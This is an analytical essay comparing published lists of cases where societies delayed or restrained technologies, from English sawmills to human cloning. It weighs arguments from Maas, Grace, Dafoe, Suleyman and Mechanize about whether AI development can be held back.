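Maas's collection is broader than his own definition of restraint. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he defines restraint as a decision to refrain "indefinitely" from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. A machine that arrived a century late does not meet that definition. Maas never claimed that it did, and citing his 160 candidates as 160 cases of restraint misreads him, because he was also surveying delay and abandonment.

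AI Impacts has two versions of its rule. The project's description requires downsides that would not "directly" affect the actor, while its list of cases refers to downsides "not imminently accruing to the decision-maker". The difference matters for slow dangers. If a company gives up a machine because it might kill everybody in 20 years, including the company's staff, the case fails the first version because the harm would affect the company directly. It could pass the second because the harm is not imminent.

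Harrison deliberately counted restraint in any form. A country could act alone or with others, and it could restrict development or deployment. He reasoned that governments have just as many options for restraining AI.

### Six hard cases

Maas's essay includes six examples that show how much depends on these rules, and on getting the history right.

Electric cars were serious rivals to petrol cars in the United States around 1900 but lost within about a decade. Maas attributes the loss to taste, saying that petrol cars seemed more masculine and appealed to people who wanted to tour the countryside. One reader of his essay found this deeply implausible and suspected the real problem was weak batteries.

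Neither seems to have been the main cause. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, analysed more than 36,000 car models and found that the slow spread of electricity grids was a key influence on which kind of car manufacturers chose to make. They estimate that if the grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, electric cars would have gained the advantage, especially in large cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, reports that electric cars' market share might have reached 68–79%.

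Batteries were less of a handicap for early electric cars than readers might assume. Taalbi and Nielsen wrote in Scientific American that the cars could travel about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. The cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance.

Ideas about masculinity may have mattered more later. *Electric cars were once marketed as 'women's cars'* describes the gendered marketing as a response to poor infrastructure and to growing differences in range and speed. Once people thought of electric cars as women's cars, it was harder for the cars to recover, even though falling electricity prices had made them cheaper to run. The historian Gijs Mom (1997) doubts that any single explanation is enough, and argues that the causes varied by time, place and type of vehicle.

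On any of these accounts, electric cars were delayed because buyers and manufacturers preferred something else, not because anyone decided that Americans should do without them.

Sawmills were operating in continental Europe by the 14th century, but England had almost none until the late 18th. Maas attributes this to the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed them.

Cooney (1991), in *Eighteenth Century Britain's Missing Sawmills*, confirms that people held this belief and that it was almost certainly false, since a search of parliamentary records found no such law. The earliest printed statement of it he found dates from 1734. Bowett (2008), in *London's First Commercial Sawmill*, quotes much the same words from a dictionary of 1726. People may have believed it before anyone printed it, but a belief first recorded in the 1720s or 1730s is a poor explanation for what did not happen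 over the previous 400 years.

Investors had other reasons to stay away. Charles I forbade the use of one wind-powered mill in 1635. Another was built near London in about 1663, and riots are said to have forced its owner to abandon it. In May 1768 a mob led by hand sawyers partly destroyed a mill that the merchant Charles Dingley had just built at Limehouse. Robert Dossie wrote about sawmills that year for the Society of Arts, which had offered prizes for building one. In one passage he called the supposed ban "perhaps" the principal cause, but in another he gave most weight to the fear of violence.

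Bowett stresses a third reason Dossie gave, that mills were unprofitable. Importing boards from Dutch or Baltic mills cost less than importing logs and paying English sawyers to cut them. That explains why merchants bought foreign boards, but high wages for hand sawing should also have made an English mill more attractive.

Import duties may have been the deciding factor. Softwood importers paid the same duty on 120 boards whatever their size, and the rate rose from 5% in 1660 to 30% by the 1750s. They began to favour large boards, which needed more cutting in England, so they had a reason to invest in machinery. Dingley built his mill soon afterwards. Still, Cooney argues in *Eighteenth Century British Sawmills* that the explanation has to include the sawyers' hostility as well as business considerations.

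Parliament did not ban sawmills, and investors who worried about penalties and riots were worried about themselves. A real ban would have made this a strong case of restraint. The dictionaries said its purpose was to keep sawmills from ruining many families, which is a concern about harm to other people.

The flying shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733, carries thread across a loom so that the weaver doesn't have to pass it by hand. If Maas is right that nobody had noticed the opportunity during the previous 5,000 years of weaving, then nobody could have turned it down, and the delay is not evidence about whether people can resist a technology they know about.

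It is unclear why the United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft. It spent about 15 years and $1 billion on them before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961. Maas cites both risk and cost, while Kennedy's stated reason was that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. Risk and cost are hard to separate because the crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, and the extra weight made the aircraft perform worse. But that danger was to the air force's own crews, and AI Impacts' definition would require the programme to have ended over harm to others, such as people living where a reactor might crash.

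Japan's 250-year firearms ban, which Maas includes among technologies that arrived late, was really a set of restrictions. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled from the early 1600s until the 1860s, licensed gunsmiths and limited who could own guns, largely to protect its own power. Farmers still used guns to keep animals off their crops, and lords kept them in their armouries. Gunmaking changed little in this period, partly because the country was at peace and had little need for better weapons. The ban had looked like the clearest case among Maas's late arrivals of a decision that a society should go without a technology.

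Maas is right that the United States abandoned Project West Ford, but it did so after trying the technology over the objections of astronomers, who said the needles might interfere with their observations. A first attempt to disperse the needles failed in 1961, but a second in May 1963 released hundreds of millions into orbit, and engineers bounced radio signals off the belt they formed. The United States never built a permanent belt, largely because communications satellites worked better.

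All six examples appear in Maas's essay. The next table shows how they would fare under the other three rules.

| Case | Closest thing to a decision against it | Grace | AI Impacts | Harrison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle | None | No | No | No |
| Electric cars | Buyers and makers preferred petrol | No | No | No |
| English sawmills | A royal order against one mill | Unlikely | No | Unlikely, since the rioters were defending their jobs |
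| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Cancellation in 1961 | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| Tokugawa firearms | Licensing and limits on ownership | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| Project West Ford | No permanent belt after the 1963 test | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly, given the astronomers' objections |

No case clearly qualifies under any of them. A looser criterion generally produces a longer list, but each entry is then weaker evidence about whether people can choose to go without a technology. Maas counts the flying shuttle and a cancelled weapon as one case each, although only the weapon involved a choice to go without.

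A stricter rule does not always produce a shorter list. AI Impacts has the strictest rule but lists 14 resisted temptations, while Grace lists ten. The 14 include cases that AI Impacts had not checked against its rule, as it had investigated only three.

A strict definition of restraint also causes problems. Governments usually have several reasons for cancelling something, so requiring one kind of motive will either exclude many real decisions or tempt researchers to simplify them. Lists would be more useful if researchers kept the mixed cases and recorded separately whether anyone made a decision, what they were worried about and who would have benefited. Readers could then count only the entries that are relevant to their question.

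### What the published entries cover

The four collections together have 52 published entries, counting all 17 on AI Impacts' page and 19 examples from Maas's essay rather than the 160 in his table. These figures are rough because some entries are single projects and others are whole fields, and because Maas's total depends on how one groups the missiles and missile defences he lists.

| Field | Maas | Grace | AI Impacts | Harrison |
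|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military equipment | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Medicine, biology, food and research on people | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Energy, climate and industrial chemicals | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Manufacturing, transport and construction | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Computing | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 17 | 6 |

The two earliest lists have little in common, even though Grace drew on Maas's work. Most of his published examples are military, while half of hers concern medicine, biology or research on people. The difference probably reflects their criteria. Maas accepted any motive for restraint, and governments cancel weapons for many reasons. Grace looked for concern about safety or ethics, which is easiest to find where a regulator or an ethics committee has to give permission.

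Harrison's cases are mostly environmental. Environmental groups have protested against technologies for decades, so a researcher looking for protest will find many of their campaigns.

The collections also differ in when and where the restraint happened, and in who held back.

| Collection | Period | Countries or regions it names | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas | Before 1733 to the early 1990s, mostly the Cold War | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, India, Japan | Mainly governments and armed forces |
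| Grace | Mostly undated; the dated examples start in the 1970s | United States, European Union, China | Mainly regulators and scientists |
| AI Impacts | Mostly since the 1960s, with one case from early in the Second World War | United States, France, Germany and Italy in its case studies; otherwise "some countries" | Governments, scientists, drug companies and ethics boards |
| Harrison | 1960s to 2023 | United States, Britain, Germany, Sweden, Kazakhstan, the European Union | Mainly governments, sometimes universities |

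Few of those who held back were companies, although companies are the main developers of AI. Drug companies are the clearest exception, and they were waiting for permission from regulators and ethics boards.

Nuclear weapons are the only technology in all four collections. Nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food are in every collection except Maas's essay, and biological weapons are in every collection except Harrison's. CFCs are among Harrison's cases and among those AI Impacts lists but has not investigated. Excalibur, the X-ray laser project, appears in Maas's essay and on AI Impacts' page, though AI Impacts does not list it among its resisted temptations.

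The compilers sometimes disagreed about whether to include a technology. AI Impacts lists the use of nuclear explosions in construction as a plausible resisted temptation, and Maas includes the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. Harrison rejected an American example of each technology because he was looking for cases shaped by protest, which is not a requirement for the other two lists.

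The authors borrowed from one another, so these repetitions are not independent confirmation. Six of AI Impacts' 11 uninvestigated temptations are also on Grace's list. One of them, studies prevented by ethics review and European data rules, closely matches her complaint about her own survey. Grace had also linked to a page that might later list more cases.

Researchers who borrow from one another's lists can spread mistakes as well as good examples. Harrison, who thanks Maas for comments, cites the supposed masculinity of petrol cars as evidence that societies can steer a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the economy and leads to many other technologies. A reader who saw the claim in both Maas and Harrison might think that two researchers had confirmed it.

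### What is thin or missing

Cases from outside Europe, the United States and Canada are scarce. Grace mentions China's imprisonment of the scientist who edited babies' genes. Maas includes cases from India and Japan. His single entry on abandoned nuclear weapons programmes must also cover several other countries, including South Africa, but he does not name them. Harrison mentions only in passing that Mexico banned solar geoengineering experiments in January 2023, although the national government made the decision openly and within months of Make Sunsets releasing balloons there.

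Commercial software is missing. The four computing entries are the delay to neural networks, the Soviet network OGAS, the Pentagon's thinking machines and the "AI winters". None of these is a program that a company could have sold but chose not to sell. The closest matches are the 61 cancelled government systems that Harrison set aside. They show that restraint over software does happen, and someone could investigate them further without searching for new cases.

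The lists also contain few cases in which restraint later collapsed. Harrison discusses some that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gives in his book *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman writes that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, although Jewish and Armenian printers had worked there long before then. His other examples are Japan, which shut out the world for almost 300 years, and imperial China, which refused to import British manufactures. He argues that none of this restraint worked in the long run. That matters for anyone compiling a list, because an entry that records when restraint began but not when it ended makes a temporary success look like a lasting one.

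Only AI Impacts dates most of its main cases, and it describes all three that it investigated as continuing "to present". That may have been fair in 2023, but all three kinds of restraint have since weakened in some places. To stay useful, a list needs an end date for each case and someone who keeps checking the cases.

Failed attempts at restraint are the largest gap, and the sawmills show how a list can miss them. The 1768 attack did not stop Dingley. Parliament gave him £2,000 and made it a felony to damage a sawmill, and by 1783 the Society of Arts announced that sawmills were firmly established in England. Cooney thinks they became widespread only later, with steam power, but he describes more failed attempts to stop them. Sawyers destroyed two horse-powered mills in London in about 1805, then petitioned Parliament against steam mills, especially in the 1820s and 1840s, without success.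 By about 1850 London had 68 steam sawmills.

Maas's entry covers the centuries without sawmills but leaves out the decades in which sawyers fought the mills and lost. Listing each episode separately would give a considerably different impression, because the list would then contain one long delay that hardly anyone chose and several deliberate attempts at restraint that failed.

### Bans and acts of resistance

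Two projects from 2026 use quite different criteria, and each avoids some of these problems.

Keller and Appelman (2026), in *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, sort bans into three types by the justification people offer for them: geopolitical measures, measures to protect vulnerable people, and bans in the public interest. A government might give the first kind of justification for blocking an app from a country it distrusts, and the second for keeping children off social media. Keller and Appelman treat a ban primarily as a form of argument through which governments assert authority and democratic control over technology. They think scholars should work out what technology bans are before debating whether they are legitimate.

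Classifying motives by the reasons officials give is more practical than trying to discover what they really wanted. Two researchers can read the same speech and agree on the stated reason, whereas Maas had to judge from the outside whether a government dropped a weapon out of fear, thrift or infighting. But officials may give one reason to hide another. A minister might ban a technology in the name of children's safety to help a domestic company, and the ban would still count as protection. The approach also misses restraint without a public justification, such as the long taboo on publishing about geoengineering.

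The typology also highlights that the four collections include few cases of governments keeping out a technology because of who supplies it. Such a ban is an odd kind of restraint, since the country may accept the same technology from a domestic company. Under Grace's test it might count as a safety measure, but it would slow the technology very little.

Keller and Appelman also observe that bans are rarely complete, and this holds for several entries on the older lists. Europe stopped approving new genetically modified crops but kept importing many such products, and Japan restricted guns but kept using them. Recording these cases only as bans overstates how much people gave up.

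The AI Resist List departs further from the earlier collections because it does not require a technology to have been held back. The journalist Karen Hao launched it in May 2026 with a team of researchers, journalists and scholars to collect examples of people resisting the AI industry. According to *Karen Hao's AI Resist List* (2026), it began with roughly 30 examples, plus eight projects building alternatives. The introduction to *The AI Resist List* describes them as a sample meant to show different approaches, not a comprehensive survey. The list groups them by what they put pressure on, such as the industry's funding, data, labour or data centres.

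Molnar (2026), whose laboratory at York University in Canada supported the project, describes some of the entries in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*. In Japan, a union petitioned a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helped set wages, and the dispute ended in agreements that favoured the union. In New Mexico, community members sued over their county's approval of a huge data centre. In Chile, residents of a town near Santiago spent 12 hours pretending to be a chatbot and answered 25,000 questions from people in 68 countries, to make users think about the burden AI places on communities like theirs.

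These are all acts of resistance, but few would count as restraint on any of the older lists. The Japanese union wanted information about a system and did not need IBM to switch it off. The Chilean event could succeed without holding back any product. Some entries involve building technology, such as a speech-recognition tool for the Māori language that *Tech Futures* (Ruth and Meyers, 2026) describes as based on the community's consent.

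Still, the list covers some things that the others cover poorly. It includes current disputes over commercial AI, and it could include failed campaigns, since Molnar says it is not an argument that resistance always succeeds. Nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from the "Global Majority", broadly Africa, Asia, Latin America and other places outside the West. This is partly because the organisers gave the initial search to two journalists who worked in Arabic and Spanish. The Western bias of the older lists may therefore be partly due to who did the searching, and not only to where restraint happened.

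The way the organisers chose entries also limits what anyone can infer from the list. They contacted every group before publication and included none without its consent, except for one person they couldn't reach, whose case a lawsuit had documented extensively. This protects people who might face retaliation. But groups that have given up and dissolved are hard to contact, and groups that lost badly may not want publicity, so the list probably includes too few failures. Hao also says the project "centers hope", which is a sensible way to encourage people but gives the organisers a reason to prefer inspiring examples. To learn how often resistance works, a researcher would have to choose a type of dispute in advance, such as planned data centres in one country, and follow every case to its end.

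## Whether the record shows restraint to be common or rare

Grace and Maas think people hold technologies back more often than most observers suppose. Other writers think restraint is rare wherever a technology brings real power, or that it never lasts. They look at longer periods, in which most societies that did without a powerful technology eventually acquired it. Nobody on either side has counted technologies systematically, so each writer's conclusion depends heavily on how they generalize from a few examples.

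### Machines that nobody wants

Grace's broadest claim is that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Her first example is a machine that sprays excrement in people's eyes. Engineers could easily build one, but probably nobody has.

She expects readers to object that people who call technology inevitable don't have pointless machines in mind. She replies that if a superintelligent system would probably destroy the world as soon as someone gave it a task, it is at least as useless to its makers as the eye-spraying machine. They might build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would drive them to build it.

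The point about incentives is fair as long as the developers agree that the system would be disastrous. Grace recognises that they may not, or that they may expect to enjoy the benefits for some time before the harm arrives. For those cases she relies on her list of valuable technologies instead of useless machines.

A single useless machine that could be built but hasn't been is enough to disprove, taken literally, Andy Grove's claim that "Whatever can be done, will be done." Grove, of the chipmaker Intel, wrote this in 1998, and Karpf quotes it in *The myth of technological inevitability* (2024). But useless machines are not evidence of how often people resist temptation, because anyone can imagine an unlimited number of them and so push the share of unbuilt technologies as close to 100% as they like.

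### Cases that nobody remembers

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that any count of restraint is probably too low. Some abandoned projects left no public record, and others left so little behind that nobody now realises they were ever a serious option. When historians do know about a project, they may wrongly conclude that it was hopeless and that its sponsors saw this. People also remember frightening new weapons and broken arms control agreements more readily. He compares the effect to the "anthropic shadow", the idea that people underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody would be left to observe it.

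Secrecy hides some cases, as it hid the radiological weapons programmes for decades. But if a superior rejects a missile proposal because it is unworkable, the proposal disappears just as thoroughly as one rejected out of fear, so the lost projects would include both kinds. Maas found genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only a few of the cases he knew about, and there is no obvious reason to expect a much higher proportion among those he didn't.

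Forgotten technologies also include some that people built and used. In *No True Scotland*, an essay of May 2026, Maas describes wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan built in the second century near what is now Peshawar. Lightning eventually burned them down. Maas uses the historian Benjamin Breen's term "wooden stupa effect" for the problem that the surviving record consists of whatever happened not to burn. This is a good reason to doubt that historians know the full range of past technology, but the towers aren't a case of restraint, since the Kushan did build them. If historians have lost track of adopted technologies as well as abandoned ones, they undercount both cases of restraint and technologies overall, so the estimated rate of restraint could be too high or too low.

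Maas's point about hindsight is stronger. Once a government has cancelled a weapon, nobody goes on testing it, so it is easy to claim either that it would never have worked or that it would have. The United States spent 15 years on nuclear-powered aircraft without getting a useful one, and an enthusiast can still claim that five more years would have been enough. The best evidence would be what engineers and officials expected before the decision, which researchers have to look for one case at a time.

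Dafoe disputes one of Maas's examples, the suggestion that early enthusiasm for symbolic AI may have delayed neural networks by decades. He thinks neural networks were not yet workable. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that researchers had the main ideas for training them long before they could afford the computing power to make them useful. He thinks such breakthroughs can't have much effect until computing is cheap, and that somebody will soon find them once any doctoral student can afford to experiment. If he is right, more funding in the early decades would have achieved little, and the case barely counts as a delay.

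### Technologies that spread through the whole economy

Suleyman asks in *The Coming Wave* whether people have ever said no to a technology like AI. He compares it with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing, and concludes that for these, "proliferation is the default". He dismisses the Ottoman, Japanese and Chinese refusals because none of them lasted. He also gives little weight to modern bans, writing that countries routinely break the one on chemical weapons. He treats nuclear weapons as the one possible exception, but points out that they are extremely hard to develop and that the world has come close to nuclear war. He therefore thinks even slowing AI down is probably not an option, and instead proposes an Apollo programme for AI safety and rules requiring companies to fund more safety research.

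His historical cases are much better evidence that restraint eventually ends than that it can't slow anything down. The delay in officially adopting the printing press probably hurt Ottoman readers, but it lasted more than 250 years after Gutenberg.

The comparison class is also biased, because general-purpose technologies are to some extent widespread by definition. If people had suppressed a promising technology early on, it would never have spread through the economy, so nobody would call it general-purpose. A fairer test would start with technologies that looked as though they might transform the economy and find out what happened to them.

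One of Harrison's two replies to Suleyman is that the long run can be very long, and a short pause might be all that safety requires. He cites general-purpose technologies that people did slow down, including nanotechnology, which he says suffered from funding cuts in the early 2000s. His other examples are weaker, since OGAS affected only one country and early electric cars were held back mainly by electricity supply.

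Harrison also replies that general-purpose technologies are the wrong reference class. AI may resemble electricity in what it does, he argues, but that doesn't make the two equally hard to restrain, because restraint depends on who is developing a technology and why others object to it. Individual tinkerers such as Benjamin Franklin and Alexander Graham Bell developed many of the modern general-purpose technologies, and as far as he knows they were not in an arms race. People adopted some older ones, such as fire, before there were states to restrain them. By contrast, a few very rich companies are building the most advanced AI, amid rivalry between the United States and China. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines to defend their livelihoods, whereas most people who protest against advanced AI fear a catastrophe.

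Harrison is right that a technology's effects don't determine how easily people can restrain it. But his contrast is mainly about invention, while Suleyman's claim is about spread. Large companies and governments brought electricity to whole countries, regardless of who first experimented with it. It is also unclear whether the difference Harrison describes makes restraint easier or harder, since a handful of companies is easier to regulate than thousands of tinkerers but has far more money for lobbying. Harrison's preferred class of cases also has its own bias because it omits protests that failed.

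Maas calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis" in *No True Scotland*. One person compares AI with electricity, another with nuclear weapons or social media, and each comparison leads to a different conclusion about restraint. The argument can continue indefinitely unless they first agree on what makes a comparison good.

### Rivals who do not hold back

Dafoe's argument has an advantage over Suleyman's because it explains why we should expect restraint to end. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls a well-known remark that technology only opens a door and forces nobody to go through it. He answers that military and economic competition forces people through. Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

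When a new technology appears, many groups can ignore it. But if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others face pressure to do the same, because otherwise they can gradually lose land, trade or people to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants it. People can also feel the pressure without a war, because they see what might happen and prepare for it.

Dafoe uses this to explain why scholars of technology disagree. Those who study particular decisions find people arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs, while those who study centuries find steady trends that nobody seems to have chosen. He compares them to scientists studying the sea, who correctly observe different things: that wind makes ripples, that stones make waves, or that the water rises and falls with the Moon. By the same reasoning, a historian could see a great deal of restraint in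 any given decade and very little over 500 years.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says the shogunate gathered the gunmakers and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. He overstates this, since licensed gunsmiths kept working and farmers kept shooting at animals, but Japan certainly fell behind. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to use if they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return in a year with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe calls Japan's choice "time limited" because it lasted only until foreigners decided to end it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe would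 have had much less freedom.

Dafoe's other example is British electricity. Following the historian Thomas Hughes, he says that Britain kept local power stations because they suited its idea of local democracy, and moved to a national grid only when the cost became excessive around the Second World War. The date is doubtful, because Parliament had already provided for a national grid in 1926. In any case, the British gave up an expensive way of organising electricity, not electricity itself, so the example is weak evidence about whether a country can forgo a technology altogether.

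The mechanism is plausible and is the best reason to think that restraint on powerful technologies tends to be temporary. But Dafoe's evidence has much the same weakness as the lists. He looked for a society that had defied competitive pressure, and he says few cases are as clean as Japan's. One well-chosen case can illustrate how restraint ends, but we can't tell from it how many other societies held back and never faced a foreign fleet like Perry's.

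Maas sees a survivorship bias in arguments from competition. Historians know most about the societies that won, so they can easily credit those victories to technology. *No True Scotland* gives some counterexamples. Established Bronze Age states fell to rivals with a narrower range of technology, such as the Sea Peoples. Complex supply chains sometimes made states more vulnerable to ecological shocks, and peoples without central bureaucracies often did well alongside empires. Maas accepts that competition can matter a great deal. His examples suggest only that it also selects for things other than technology and does not always favor more advanced technology.

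Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that culture is now much more global. He thinks fear of falling behind a rival still moves governments, but the pressure today may be weaker than his historical examples imply.

### England's machines

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask whether regulation could stop AI from causing explosive growth, which they define as world output rising by at least 30% in a year, roughly ten times the current rate. They write that the historical record on restraining technologies that could raise output tenfold is sparse because few if any such technologies have existed. The closest comparisons they find are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

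England tried to keep its industrial machines from other countries by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines and blueprints out, and skilled workers left anyway. By then the policy looked futile, and the government repealed it.

England's attempt to keep steam engines from its competitors shows how hard it is to withhold a valuable technology from people who want it. England used the engines enthusiastically itself, so this is not an example of failed restraint. The case would be more relevant if several countries had agreed to do without steam engines and one had broken the agreement. It is relevant to AI policies in which a leading country tries to slow its rivals by denying them equipment.

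The record is also too sparse to show whether restraint of a technology this size is impossible or happens fairly often. The only two cases are farming and industrial machinery, and both spread. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people have a one in three chance of holding back any such technology. The chance that both would spread anyway is two thirds times two thirds, or 44%.

Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation may well delay AI's economic effects but is unlikely to block explosive growth. They expect the control of AI to resemble the control of nuclear weapons more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because the incentives to adopt AI are so large. They describe arms control as real but imperfect, and it has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading.

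### Mechanize and its critics

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes the boldest version of the argument. In its 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*, the company claims that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. In its view, people can help bring about full automation or wait for others to do it, but they cannot prevent it.

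Mechanize offers two kinds of evidence for the general claim. One is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found a way to smelt aluminium in 1886. The other is that isolated civilisations converge. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found people who had been separate from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years yet had irrigation, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

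Both observations suggest that an invention rarely depends on one person. If Hall had kept quiet about aluminium, Héroult would have published anyway. This is a serious problem for restraint by a single inventor but much less of one for restraint by a society, because the conditions that lead two people to the same discovery may also lead two governments to fear it.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay section by section. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. Drago, who co-founded the company Workshop Labs, thinks that Mechanize similarly treats technology as predestined and so excuses people who speed up harmful work. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and that the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no carts to use on it. Some historians blame the lack of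 suitable animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs. He adds that the Romans knew how to make extremely durable concrete, but that this knowledge was then lost for nearly two thousand years.

These cases count against the view that all societies follow one path in one order. In the terms the lists use, they are delays rather than restraint, since there is no sign that the Aztecs considered the cart and rejected it. The history of the wheel shows that a useful idea can go unused for centuries, but it is little help in judging whether people can refuse a technology.

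Mechanize also makes a narrower claim that is harder to dismiss. It argues that attempts to prevent a technology's development will fail where the advantage it offers is quick and overwhelming, though people may be able to delay it or regulate its use. Nuclear energy is easy to restrict, in its view, because coal, gas and hydroelectric power supply electricity at a similar price. Mechanize thinks the real test is a technology that offers something unique, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries developed despite international efforts to limit them.

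Several cases on the lists fit the claim that people rarely forgo a technology they cannot replace. Germany could close its reactors because it had other sources of power, and governments lost interest in radiological weapons once they had hydrogen bombs. Drago offers renewable energy as a counterexample, since governments paid to develop it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it is now competitive on cost. But in that case governments helped create a substitute, and the world still burns coal. The example supports his practical advice to build attractive alternatives to full automation more than it undermines the claim.

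His other examples have a similar limitation, because they show people speeding technologies up. The Apollo programme put people on the Moon long before ordinary economic incentives would have. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with large donations, and released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. These examples still count against Mechanize's broad claim, because people who can make a technology arrive years early could also have let it arrive later by doing nothing. But they don't show that people can hold back a technology once its value is obvious to everyone.

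Drago's best objection is that the narrower claim may be impossible to refute. If people restrain a technology, Mechanize can reply that its advantage can't have been overwhelming. If a society goes without something useful for a thousand years, Mechanize can reply that the society eventually got it. To make the claim testable, someone would have to judge how large a technology's advantage was from what people knew at the time, before looking at whether they restrained it.

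In *No True Scotland*, Maas worries about a related defence of determinism, in which people dismiss every premodern counterexample on the grounds that it did not come from a properly technological society. He finds problems with several ways of defining such a society, including by its monumental buildings, lasting art, human welfare or resilience. Industrialisation is the most serious candidate. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism works like a force field, making the direction of technical change far more predictable in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas replies that premodern societies were far from static, and that historians still disagree about which earlier technologies made the Industrial Revolution possible. He would accept cases from all societies as evidence and then decide how much weight each deserves.

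That is a sensible rule for collecting evidence, but most of the dispute is about how much weight each case should get. Maas agrees that we can learn more from recent societies similar to our own. If Heilbroner is even partly right, a ruler who kept out a machine in 1650 faced less pressure than a government would today, and a list full of old cases will make restraint look easier than it now is.

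Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, argues against Mechanize from the opposite direction. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated, but he thinks it is becoming more so, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose which of the available technologies to pursue. On this view, past failures are a poor guide because humanity is changing. The nuclear test ban and the protection of the ozone layer fit his optimism, though the present rivalry between great powers does not. The historical record can't settle whether he is right, because his claim concerns a degree of coordination that has never existed.

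### The clone that never came

Human cloning is a useful test because people at the time wrote that it was inevitable and predicted when it would happen. Karpf found the predictions while reading old issues of WIRED, a technology magazine. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton stopped federal funding for research on human cloning, and governments elsewhere took similar steps. WIRED's writers were sure that this would make no difference. In 1998 the magazine published an essay by Richard Seed, a physicist who had announced that he would clone a human before anybody could ban it. He wrote that if he didn't, someone else would. The magazine predicted on its February 2001 cover that somebody would clone a human within 12 months. The president of one biotechnology company told WIRED that it had probably happened already because it was so easy.

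When Karpf wrote in 2024, human cloning still existed only in science fiction and conspiracy theories. He believes that calling cloning "inevitable" was always a rhetorical device, which let enthusiasts discuss when it would come without asking whether it should.

It is less clear that restraint was the reason. Karpf gives a lot of weight to money, because basic research is expensive, private investors avoid it until the science is fairly settled, and the government had withdrawn its support. Cloning was also difficult, since it took 277 attempts to produce Dolly. Demand may have been weak as well, because people who wanted to influence their children's genes could look to gene editing instead. The funding ban belongs on a list of restraint because it was a deliberate decision, unlike the technical difficulty or any weak demand.

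Karpf also thinks the lone scientist who breaks all the rules is a fantasy, because a research team would have to deceive its university's ethics board and every member would risk being fired. Karpf is right about most scientists, but a researcher in China broke the rules by editing babies' genes and went to prison for it, so norms and penalties can make such experiments very rare but not impossible.

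Human cloning is strong evidence that confident predictions of inevitability can be wrong. It is weak evidence against Dafoe's argument or the narrower claim by Mechanize, because no country would have become richer or better armed by cloning people. It also doesn't show how often such predictions fail, because Karpf chose one that had failed. A researcher could find out by collecting every technology that a magazine called inevitable between, say, 1995 and 2005 and checking what became of each. This would give the share of predictions that failed, which none of the lists provides.

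### Why a list cannot give a rate

Maas has about 160 candidate cases. Suppose that researchers check all of them and confirm half as cases of restraint. Whether 80 is a lot depends on that total, the number of tempting technologies people could have held back.

The table gives the rate for three invented totals. The last column assumes that Maas is right about undercounting and that there is one forgotten case for every known one. The 80 forgotten cases were missing from the total too, so they have to be added to both the count of restraint cases and the total. With 200 known technologies, for example, the rate becomes 160 out of 280.

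| Tempting technologies (invented) | Held back, if there are 80 cases | Held back, if another 80 were forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Restraint is common if there were only 200 tempting technologies, but rare if there were 5,000, even if the number of cases is doubled. Uncertainty about the total therefore matters much more than moderate undercounting. Very large undercounting would make a difference. If researchers had missed nine cases for every one they found, adding the missed cases to 5,000 known technologies would give a rate of 800 out of 5,720, or 14%.

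The same numbers show how counting useless machines makes restraint look more common than it is. People held back 80 of the 5,000 tempting technologies. If we add a million pointless ones that nobody built, 99.5% of the total do not exist. It is then true that the world pursues very few technologies, but people have still resisted only 1.6% of the ones that tempted them.

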